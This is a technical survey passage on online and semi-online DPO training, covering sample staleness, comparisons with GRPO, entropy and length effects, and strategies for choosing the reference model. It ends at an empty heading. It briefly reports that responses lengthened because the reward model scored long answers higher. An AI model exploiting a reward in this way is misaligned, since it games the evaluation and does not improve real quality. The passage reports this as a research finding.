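In its pure form, online DPO alternates between two programs, a generator and a trainer. The generator is the copy of the policy that writes responses, and it usually runs on software built for fast text generation. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) measured one such library generating text 12 times as fast as ordinary training software with a 7-billion-parameter model. The trainer has no pairs to learn from while the generator is writing, and the generator has to wait for new weights while the trainer computes an update. Developers can avoid much of this waiting by letting the generator keep old weights for a while, but the policy then trains on pairs from a slightly outdated version of itself.

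The refresh interval $s$, introduced earlier, is the number of training updates between refreshes of the generator. If $s$ exceeds the total number of updates in the run, training amounts to offline DPO, because the generator never gets new weights.

### The age of a pair

A pair's staleness is the number of times the trainer has updated the policy since the version that generated the pair. Staleness over the first eight updates is as follows.

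| Schedule | Age of the pairs at updates 1 to 8 | Average age in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Online, $s = 1$ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Semi-online, $s = 4$ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Offline, $s = \infty$ | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | about half the run |
| Asynchronous, one batch behind | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the average age of the generating model, measured in updates. If the model is refreshed every $s$ updates, its age runs from 0 to $s-1$ within each interval and averages $(s-1)/2$. The average age is 4.5 for $s = 10$ and 49.5 for $s = 100$. In an offline run of 1,500 updates, it is about 750.

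The bottom row of the table shows asynchronous training, in which the generator and the trainer work at the same time. Even refreshing the generator after every update leaves the pairs stale, because the trainer is always working on an earlier batch. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the example of a trainer that runs four batches behind and so always learns from samples of age four. A developer can also combine this lag with less frequent refreshes. If the generator writes the next $s$ batches while the trainer works through the current $s$, the ages run from $s$ to $2s-1$.

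Long responses add to the delay. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits a sample's age into the updates that pass while the generator is writing it and those that pass while it waits for the trainer. For preference pairs, the wait includes the judge's time, which is negligible with a small reward model but could easily be most of the wait when the judge is a person.

### Semi-online DPO against both extremes

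Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct test of $s$ for DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two tasks, one with checkable answers and one without.

The checkable task was mathematics, with problems from NuminaMath. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and the researchers paired a random correct response, as the chosen one, with a random incorrect response, as the rejected one. They skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, which removed about half of each batch. The other task was open-ended chat, with 1,000 prompts that real users had typed into ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair.

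The comparison included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that had become the usual way to train models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, eight in the main maths runs. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one −0.25. DPO would use one correct and one incorrect answer and discard the other six.

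The first three results columns show percentage accuracy on maths tests. AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, and the Arena-Hard chat scores come from GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
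| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, $s = 1$ | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator every hundred updates worked as well as refreshing it every update. On Math500, both beat offline DPO by about five points, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6. Those errors come from sampling fifty answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs. On AMC23, the standard errors are about five points, which is too large to rank the online and semi-online methods.

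The chat results mostly fit the paper's summary, which describes semi-online and online DPO as similar. However, semi-online DPO with $s = 10$ scored 43.0 on Arena-Hard, against 50.4 for online DPO, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. On the three other combinations of chat benchmark and judge, the same model came within two points of online DPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues also found $s = 100$ too unstable for chat with the settings they used. One possible reason is that the prompts repeated. Chat training used batches of 32 from a set of 1,000 prompts, so a generator with $s = 100$ answered each prompt about three times before it was refreshed. In mathematics, 100 batches of 64 used only 6,400 of some 260,000 problems. But the two tasks also had different optimiser settings and a different $\beta$ (0.1 for maths, 0.01 for chat), so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.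 In the maths runs, they also replaced the reference model at each refresh, so some of the gain over offline DPO may come from the newer reference.

### Entropy and response length

A run can reach a good score and still have a problem, such as a sharp loss of entropy in the policy's next-token probabilities. This entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly certain of the next one. Lanchantin and colleagues found that in mathematics, entropy fell sharply in every run except offline DPO. That exception may not be real, because they measured entropy on newly generated responses, and in the offline run those came from the unchanged starting model. Entropy fell less in chat.

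Low entropy is a particular problem for a method that learns from differences between samples. When a policy gives nearly the same answer each time, more groups contain only correct or only wrong answers, and these groups yield no preference pair. The researchers tried adding an entropy reward to the loss, at several strengths, and found it hard to keep entropy stable.

Response length changed in opposite directions in the two tasks. In chat, responses grew because the reward model gives long answers higher scores, so the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best reward after correcting for length. In some maths runs, responses shrank to almost nothing and the reward fell with them. This happened when the reference model stayed fixed and training went faster. Short answers from the starting model were more often correct than long ones, so the early pairs trained the policy to give shorter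 answers, and in the unstable runs this shortening went too far.

DPO training also diverged suddenly in some runs. Raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser, made this less common. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so when gradients are tiny it can magnify noise into a full-sized update. A larger epsilon limits this but slows training.

### Which losses tolerated stale samples in 2024

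Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with $s = 1$, so their results don't show whether DPO tolerates old samples better than reinforcement learning does. Noukhovitch and colleagues had already compared how well several losses tolerate old samples in October 2024, using TL;DR summarisation.

The generator wrote $N$ batches at once and the policy then trained on them one after another, which is the same as setting $s = N$. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and each run had 256 updates on batches of 512. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. It labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which guided the policy's training, and it scored the final summaries.

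PPO performed best with fresh samples. Its win rate dropped little at $N = 2$ but kept falling as $N$ grew. RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that needs no extra network, also got worse. Online DPO was the most robust, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

Online DPO sampled two responses per prompt and the other two methods sampled one, which might have explained its advantage. To check, the researchers fine-tuned a model on only the better of two responses. That method also failed to keep its performance on old samples, so they suggest that online DPO's advantage comes from the contrast between the responses.

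When the test was repeated for online DPO with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the larger policies lost less performance. At 2.8 billion, even $N = 64$ came close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not reduce the loss in performance.

The researchers then measured how much time asynchronous training saves when the trainer stays one batch behind.

| Task and model | Result, taking turns | Result, asynchronous | Time saved |
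|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 38% |
| School maths, Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 41% |

The paper calls the maths run "68% faster", which is the increase in speed when the time fell from 218 minutes to 129. It calls the chat run 38% faster, but that figure is the reduction in time, so the two percentages are not comparable.

To save more time when generation was the bottleneck, the researchers took two or three updates on each batch. This raised the win rate for a given number of samples at 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but moved the policy further from its starting point. When training was the bottleneck, they sampled four responses per prompt and used the best and worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap in each pair and made the asynchronous run 2.5 times as fast as ordinary training, but also increased the KL divergence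 from the starting model.

### Staleness in GRPO since then

GRPO has an explicit correction for old samples. For each token, it computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the version that wrote it. The quantity to maximise for a token with advantage $A$ is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good response stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token from a bad response has no such upper limit. If its probability has risen fivefold since the generator wrote it, it counts five times as much. Older samples produce more extreme ratios, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a small number of responses can then dominate an update.

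In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths with samples that were 8, 16 or 32 updates old. These runs collapsed at around updates 220, 150 and 130 respectively and did not recover, while the run with fresh samples stayed stable. Before each collapse, successive gradients began to point in similar directions.

Song and colleagues varied the learning rate as well as the interval, using Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The two sizes gave identical results. Each entry below is the update at which the reward collapsed.

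| Interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 8$ | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| $s = 16$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| $s = 32$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and unstable when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. This makes sense because samples go out of date only as the policy moves, and a higher learning rate moves it further per update. The time of collapse depended on the learning rate alone, but the researchers could detect a collapse only at a refresh, so this pattern partly reflects coarse measurement. They ran most settings only once.

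The table also shows that a short test can mislead developers, because halving the learning rate can double how long a run appears stable before it fails. At $s = 32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, a test of 300 updates would have found no problem.

Other work is more encouraging about old samples. In *DORA* (2026), which limits sample age to three updates, older responses looked worse, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. This finding concerns sample quality, though, and a good sample can still give a misleading gradient. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that allowing older samples slowed the first 400 updates of Qwen3-8B, most noticeably with an age limit of eight.

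Modified losses allow much longer gaps between refreshes. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate automatically when a few samples dominate, and report stable training with samples 128 updates old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) changes the clipping and blocks some updates from poor responses, and trains models for 1,024 updates between refreshes. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method designed for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming.

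None of these 2026 experiments tests DPO, and their results may not carry over to it. The DPO maths run of Lanchantin and colleagues with $s = 100$ used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It trained without trouble, although the product of the two, $10^{-4}$, was about thirty times the smallest product at which GRPO collapsed in the Llama experiments. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and a large epsilon in Adam makes each update smaller at a given learning rate.

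The form of the DPO loss is also a reason to expect a difference. The loss contains no ratio to the generating model, and the weight on a pair, $\sigma(-m)$, never exceeds 1, so a stale pair can't dominate its batch in the same way. This can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning on the better of two responses has no such ratio either, and it worked poorly with old samples in results from 2024.

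### DPO and GRPO on the same model

If the pairs are fresh, the choice between the two losses seems to matter less than the choice between old and new data. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the losses performed about equally in mathematics, and in chat each scored better on one of the two measures in the table above. To test whether DPO loses anything by discarding most of its samples, they also paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, which makes twelve pairs from a group with two correct and six incorrect. This brought no substantial improvement, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to DPO.

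Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained small models on school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO solved 58.0%, while DPO averaged 49.8%. But DPO trained on fixed pairs and GRPO on new samples, so this is mostly another case of online training beating offline. At 0.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant scored slightly below the best offline methods, perhaps because such a small model rarely finds a correct answer to learn from, and it used 46 times as much compute.

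*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a small advantage for DPO when training a model to write plans, with a success rate of 0.21 against 0.18. The researchers' explanation is that the planner only has to rank plans for the same instruction, so the exact scores matter little.

GRPO's need for a full group is a practical disadvantage. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an update must wait until the generator has finished the last response in the group, and the other responses get older in the meantime. DPO with two samples waits for only two responses, but DPO that uses the best and worst of eight must wait for all eight, as GRPO does with a group of that size.

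### Choosing the interval

For DPO with an automatic judge, $s$ between 5 and 10 is a sensible starting point, with a short run at $s = 1$ for comparison. If the two runs match on held-out reward, response length and entropy, the developer can raise $s$ until generation no longer delays training, after which raising it further brings no benefit. The interval should also stay shorter than one pass through the prompts. Evidence supports values near 100 only for maths problems with checkable answers, when training uses a large stock of prompts and a reference model that changes at each refresh.

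The evidence for this rule comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 32 or 64. *Humanline* (2025) adds some support from instruction-following experiments, where sampling new responses about every 32 updates did not reduce performance. If a run becomes unstable, the obvious remedies are a shorter refresh interval and a lower learning rate. The GRPO results suggest halving the learning rate whenever the interval doubles, though nobody has shown that this exact relationship holds for DPO. They also suggest testing the final setting for as long as the real run will last.

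When people supply the labels, their speed puts a lower limit on staleness. At a batch size of 32, ten updates use 320 pairs. If raters need a day to judge that many, the trainer can either wait a day between refreshes or train on pairs from an earlier version of the model. The experiments on $s$ all used automatic judges, so they show how DPO handles these older pairs only to the extent that slow judging affects training in the same way as slow generation.

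### Online DPO in current training recipes

In open training recipes from 2026, DPO and GRPO are often stages of the same process. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect a model's training data, used the recipe of the open Olmo 3 models: two passes of fine-tuning on example answers, one pass of DPO on a fixed set of pairs, then 450 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. The DPO stage takes little compute, and the model learns from fresh responses only during GRPO.

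Online DPO is another option for that last stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* places it between DPO and PPO in complexity, since it needs a reward model but no network to estimate future reward. Semi-online DPO is also used outside chat and mathematics. *SVSR* (2026) uses it to train a model that reasons about images and checks its own work. Its training method keeps pairs in a buffer, trains on them for a fixed number of steps, then adds new pairs and may drop outdated ones. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins, because several separate programs have to evaluate each design and they are easier to run in large batches between training rounds.

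Both projects have many outputs to compare and an evaluation that is awkward to run inside the training loop. Human feedback is also awkward to collect there, and it often comes as a choice between two answers. The DPO loss can use that choice directly, whereas GRPO needs a score for every response in its group, which usually means training a reward model first.

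## Choosing the reference model and other anchors

In the DPO loss, the reference model limits how far training can move the policy. Offline DPO needs it for a single run, so a frozen copy of the starting model is the obvious choice. Online training can run for many rounds, and researchers differ on whether to keep the copy frozen. Guo and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference throughout, while Lanchantin and colleagues replaced it in their maths runs every time they refreshed the generator.

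An anchor is anything that limits how far an update can move the policy, and the reference model is the most common one. Developers have five main options. The memory figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, which takes up 16 GB, and exclude the policy.

| Reference | Rule | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The starting model throughout | 16 GB |
| Replaced | A copy of the current policy every $\tau$ steps | 16 GB |
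| Averaged | $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ after every step | 16 GB, or 32 GB at higher precision |
| Several | A combination of the probabilities of $K$ models | 16 GB for each |
| None | The loss uses the policy's probabilities alone | None |

### A fixed reference

A fixed reference preserves the starting model's preferences between responses that the judge rates equally. Suppose the starting model favours one of two such responses by 20 to one. The optimal policy reweights the reference by reward, and the rewards are the same, so the odds stay at 20 to one. If the rewards differ by some gap, the odds change by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$ and no further, however many new pairs arrive.

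That limit exists only if the judge is sometimes inconsistent. When a judge picks the same response every time, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite gap in reward, and the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference. Many automatic judges behave like this. With them, the number of training steps and the learning rate determine how far the policy moves, even when the reference never changes.

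Online DPO can't compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training because the pairs don't exist yet, but it can compute them once for each batch after the generator has written it. Training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the full model can also save memory, because switching the adapter off gives back the starting model, which can serve as the reference without a second copy.

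### Replacing the reference with the current policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) brought reference updating into DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They called the method TR-DPO, after "trust region", an optimisation term for the range around the current point within which a step must stay. A "hard" update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps, while a "soft" update averages the two sets of weights after every step.

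In the earlier worked example, $\beta$ was 0.1 and the gap between the two log-ratios was 5, so the margin was 0.5 and the weight had fallen to 0.378. A hard update copies the policy into the reference, which resets both log-ratios to 0 and the weight to 0.5. Training can then open another gap of 5. The total gap measured from the starting model would be 10, but the loss would include only the second 5.

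Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to reduce overoptimisation, in which a policy improves and then worsens as it moves away from the reference. They suspected that this happens partly because the loss flattens as the margin grows. The curvature of the loss contains the factor $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the probabilities of both responses are already falling when the loss flattens, training can do little to reverse the fall. Updating the reference restores the curvature. In 100 runs of a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it away from them.

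Their first tests on language models used Pythia models, offline preference pairs and $\beta = 0.05$. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each TR-DPO model with answers from ordinary DPO, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dialogue data and on TL;DR summaries. The entries are TR-DPO's win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

| Model size | Update | HH, win / loss | TL;DR, win / loss |
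|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 42.4 / 32.4 | 46.4 / 41.8 |
| 2.8B | Hard, $\tau = 512$ | 39.8 / 36.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Soft, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 35.0 / 40.6 | 40.0 / 47.8 |
| 6.9B | Hard, $\tau = 512$ | 39.6 / 37.4 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | Soft, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 40.0 / 36.0 | 43.8 / 45.0 |
| 12B | Hard, $\tau = 512$ | 39.4 / 34.2 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

These results are mixed. The 8.4% improvement for DPO on summaries, highlighted in the paper's introduction, is the best of the six TL;DR results, and in three of the six, TR-DPO lost more often than it won. With 500 comparisons, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about four points, so most of the rows don't show a clear winner.

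The results with Llama 3 8B were stronger, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$. When the researchers trained the base model on the public UltraFeedback pairs, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with ordinary DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. The Instruct model, which learned from its own responses, improved only from 40.3% to 43.5% (soft) and 42.8% (hard). Its uncorrected win rate rose by about nine points, probably in large part because its answers were longer. The Instruct setting is closer to online DPO, so a developer who already uses fresh pairs will probably see the smaller length-corrected gain. The figures for ordinary DPO came from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied.

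Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and plotted quality against the KL divergence from the starting model. Ordinary DPO and TR-DPO scored alike at small distances. At larger distances, ordinary DPO declined while TR-DPO kept improving for longer and reached a higher peak. Lowering $\beta$ alone did not achieve this. TR-DPO's best models were therefore further from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method relaxes the original limit on this distance, but argue that distance does no harm if quality improves.

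### How repeated replacement adds up

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much of the limit disappears. The calculation here is an illustration worked out from that formula, not a published result, and it assumes that every round trains to its optimum and that the rewards stay the same. If each round uses the last policy as its reference, then

$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{t-1}\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{\,r/(\beta/T)}$$

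where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. After $T$ rounds the policy is where a single round with a fixed reference and a coefficient of $\beta/T$ would have put it.

Suppose the starting model assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The first round multiplies the odds of the better response by $e$, which raises its probability to 73%. The probability stays at 73% in later rounds if the reference is fixed, but if the latest model replaces the reference after each round, every round multiplies the odds by $e$ again.

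| Probability of the better response after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Last policy as the reference | 73% | 88% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Half last policy, half previous reference | 73% | 82% | 88% | 95% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Half last policy, half starting model | 73% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% | 88% |

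In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that judges prefer the better response 52.5% of the time. After five rounds of replacing the reference model, this slight majority becomes a near certainty.

The bottom two rows mix probabilities by multiplying them. For the last row, the new reference is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \pi_t^{\,a}\,\pi_0^{\,1-a}$$

with $a = 0.5$. The log-odds then follow the rule "halve, then add 1", which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, or 88%. For any $a$ below 1, the limit is the one that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of $\beta(1-a)$. In the third row the previous reference takes the place of the starting model. The starting model's share then shrinks every round, so this kind of averaging slows the drift by half but never stops it.

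For a stream of feedback with no planned end, the difference is large. If a developer trained on each week's ratings and then replaced the reference, a preference of 50.25% to 49.75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.01, would grow to 99.4% within a year. A developer who plans a known number of rounds can compensate by multiplying $\beta$ by that number, but no value of $\beta$ is large enough when the number of rounds is open-ended.

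Real training will differ from these figures because a round usually ends well before its optimum. Rewards can also change with the policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied this with IPO, a relative of DPO in which a response's effective reward is its average chance of beating a sampled response. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Once the policy writes mostly A, response C has the highest effective reward because it beats A. The policy then moves to C, which makes B the best response. They proved that with aggressive updates and mostly on-policy samples, such a system can cycle forever. When preferences follow a consistent order and get stronger with distance along it, the policy can collapse onto extreme answers. They found similar behaviour for DPO. They also found settings that guarantee stability.

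Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to the table's in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, though its cause is less clear. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained it with DPO in cycles. The chosen responses came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newer version. The reference was the checkpoint each cycle started from. When each cycle continued from the last one's weights, the superstitious trait grew or held steady in most runs and sometimes became extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly didn't grow. In the one exception, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, growth stopped after the second cycle.

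Restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The DPO formula for chosen and rejected sources, given earlier, also predicts growth in both cases. A fully trained cycle that restarted from the original model would multiply the previous cycle's log-ratios by $1/\beta$, or ten at $\beta = 0.1$. This mostly didn't happen, so the cycles presumably ended far from their optimum, and the weights carried forward may matter more than the reference. A run that carried the weights forward but kept the original reference would separate the two effects.

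### Errors carried from one reference to the next

Replacing the reference can also preserve mistakes. If the policy learns something false in one round, it becomes the reference for the next, and the reference no longer counteracts the error. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this by training a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$. In each round, the policy wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and Fu and Xue flipped a given share of the labels at random.

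One method builds the reference model by merging the policies saved so far. The merged parameters are $\sum_t \alpha_t\theta^{(t)}$, where the $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to one. Fitting the reference adjusts only the $\alpha_t$, so that the merged model gives chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An entropy term encourages spreading the weight over several policies. Without this term, nearly all the weight went to one policy and the final win rate was 63.0%, compared with 68.4% when it was included. The method has to keep every saved policy, though only the merged model serves as the reference.

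The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the evaluator. The first round is the same for both methods.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2, last policy | Round 3, last policy | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
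| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, using the previous policy as the reference improved the model in every round. With 10% of the labels flipped, the third round undid part of the second round's gain, which is consistent with errors passing from one reference to the next. Random flips alone should weaken a preference without reversing it, so the drop needs another cause. The policy may have learned particular wrong labels, which the next reference then carried forward.

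The bottom two rows provide little evidence about accumulated noise. At 50% the labels contain no information, and neither method moves far from an even win rate. At 70% most labels are wrong, so successful learning would lower the win rate. The merged reference helped little or not at all at these levels.

Fu and Xue did not test the simplest alternative, keeping the starting model as the reference for all three rounds. Their results therefore favour a merged reference over the latest policy but don't show whether merging is better than keeping the reference fixed. The merged reference also gained almost seven points with clean labels, so protection from noise can't be its only benefit. With 10% of labels flipped, rDPO, a different loss that corrects for the flip rate, reached 65.9%, not far below the merged reference.

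### Weighted averages of old and new weights

A soft update is a moving average, and its effect depends heavily on $\alpha$. At the TR-DPO setting of $\alpha = 0.6$, the starting model's share of the reference after ten steps is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%, and the reference is on average less than one step behind the policy. Margins therefore stay near 0, and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5, whether or not the policy already ranks it correctly. This nearly removes DPO's weighting of pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues found necessary to stop the model from degenerating. Training length and learning rate then limit how far the policy moves.

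Other developers use much slower averages. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) multiply the old reference by 0.995 after each batch and add 0.005 times the new policy ($\alpha = 0.005$ in the notation above). They recommend keeping the multiplier between 0.99 and 0.997. At 0.995, the starting model's share of the reference halves about every 138 steps and is below 1% after 1,000. Such small changes are often lost in 16-bit rounding, so a developer may need to store the average in 32-bit precision, which doubles the memory it takes up.

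TUR-DPO is a DPO variant that breaks each response into a graph of claims and gives less weight to pairs whose graphs are unreliable. Abas and colleagues used it to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing a fixed reference with an averaged one. With the averaged reference, the models solved 62.8% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, against 62.4% with the fixed one, and scored 45.1% against 44.7% on open-ended factual questions. Their stated confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the averaged reference, with a calibration error of 0.087 against 0.094 on the maths problems and 0.096 against 0.102 on the factual questions.

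A difference of 0.4 points on the 1,319 maths problems is about five problems. Abas and colleagues report significance tests for their method against ordinary DPO but none for this comparison, which they say they made on five tasks but give figures for only two. They describe the differences in win rate as small, which seems right. Since the pairs were collected before training, we also can't tell from this result how an averaged reference behaves over many rounds of fresh feedback.

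### Several references at once

A developer can also hold the policy to more than one model by giving each its own KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k}\big), \qquad \sum_k\alpha_k = 1$$

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, could not find an exact solution, so they maximised a simpler lower bound instead. This is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a single virtual reference, the weighted harmonic mean of the reference models' probabilities. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) later gave the exact solution, in which the single reference is the normalised product $\prod_k(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k})^{\alpha_k}$.

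For whole responses, the two formulas differ greatly. Suppose two equally weighted references give a response log-probabilities of −100 and −150. The product's log-probability is −125 before normalising, halfway between them. The harmonic mean's is −149.3, so it depends almost entirely on the reference that gives the response the lower probability. Le and colleagues clipped the other references' log-probabilities to within a range of the first one's, because large disagreements could make training unstable. They also gave more weight to a reference when it separated the two responses more sharply.

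They combined Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, mostly with 7 billion parameters. On one of their three small datasets, the accuracy of predicted preferences rose from 54.8% with ordinary DPO to 61.3%. On general benchmarks, the average gain over DPO was 1.2%. The accuracy figures come from the implicit reward, which includes the virtual reference, so they don't directly measure whether the policy writes better answers.

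For online training, a more useful pair of references is the latest policy and the starting model. In the exact solution, equal penalties towards both give the half-and-half product in the last row of the drift table. Its normalising constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the DPO loss as $Z(x)$ did. The developer therefore averages the two references' log-probabilities for each response and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. Holding both references in memory takes 32 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, or less if the developer scores the pairs with one reference at a time.

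### No reference, and a likelihood term in its place

Removing the reference model saves the memory it uses and one scoring pass over every pair. In the simplest version, the margin becomes $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, which is equivalent to using a reference that assigns every response the same probability. The optimum then depends only on reward. In the earlier example, where the starting model favoured one response by 20 to one and the judge rated both equally, this loss would push the odds towards even. It can therefore weaken tendencies of the starting model that no judge objected to.

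Liu and colleagues list several methods of this type. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, so a response's length doesn't affect its score directly. Averaging also changes the scale of $\beta$. For a 200-token response, $\beta = 2$ applied to the average is equivalent to $\beta = 0.01$ applied to the total. CPO drops the reference model and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response with a penalty based on the odds of the two responses.

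Evidence is mixed on whether methods without a reference model perform worse. The survey cites a comparison in which ordinary DPO consistently beat two versions without a reference, and a stronger reference improved it further. In the experiments of Abas and colleagues, SimPO and ORPO solved slightly more maths problems than DPO (60.1% and 59.4% against 58.7%), but their calibration was a little worse. Both comparisons cover a single training run, where drift has less time to build up than in a continuing stream.

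A developer can also keep the reference and add the likelihood term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

In the first worked example, the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 had the same DPO loss as the pair with −1 and −6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second pair's loss is higher by 0.3.

The likelihood term anchors the policy only when the chosen responses come from another source, such as human writers or an older model. In online DPO, the policy writes both responses. If the judge picked between them at random, the term would have no effect on average, because the gradient of a model's log-likelihood averages to zero over its own samples. When the judge picks the better response, the term pushes the policy further towards what the judge prefers. It can still stop the chosen response's probability from falling, but it won't keep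 the policy near its starting point.

### Choosing β

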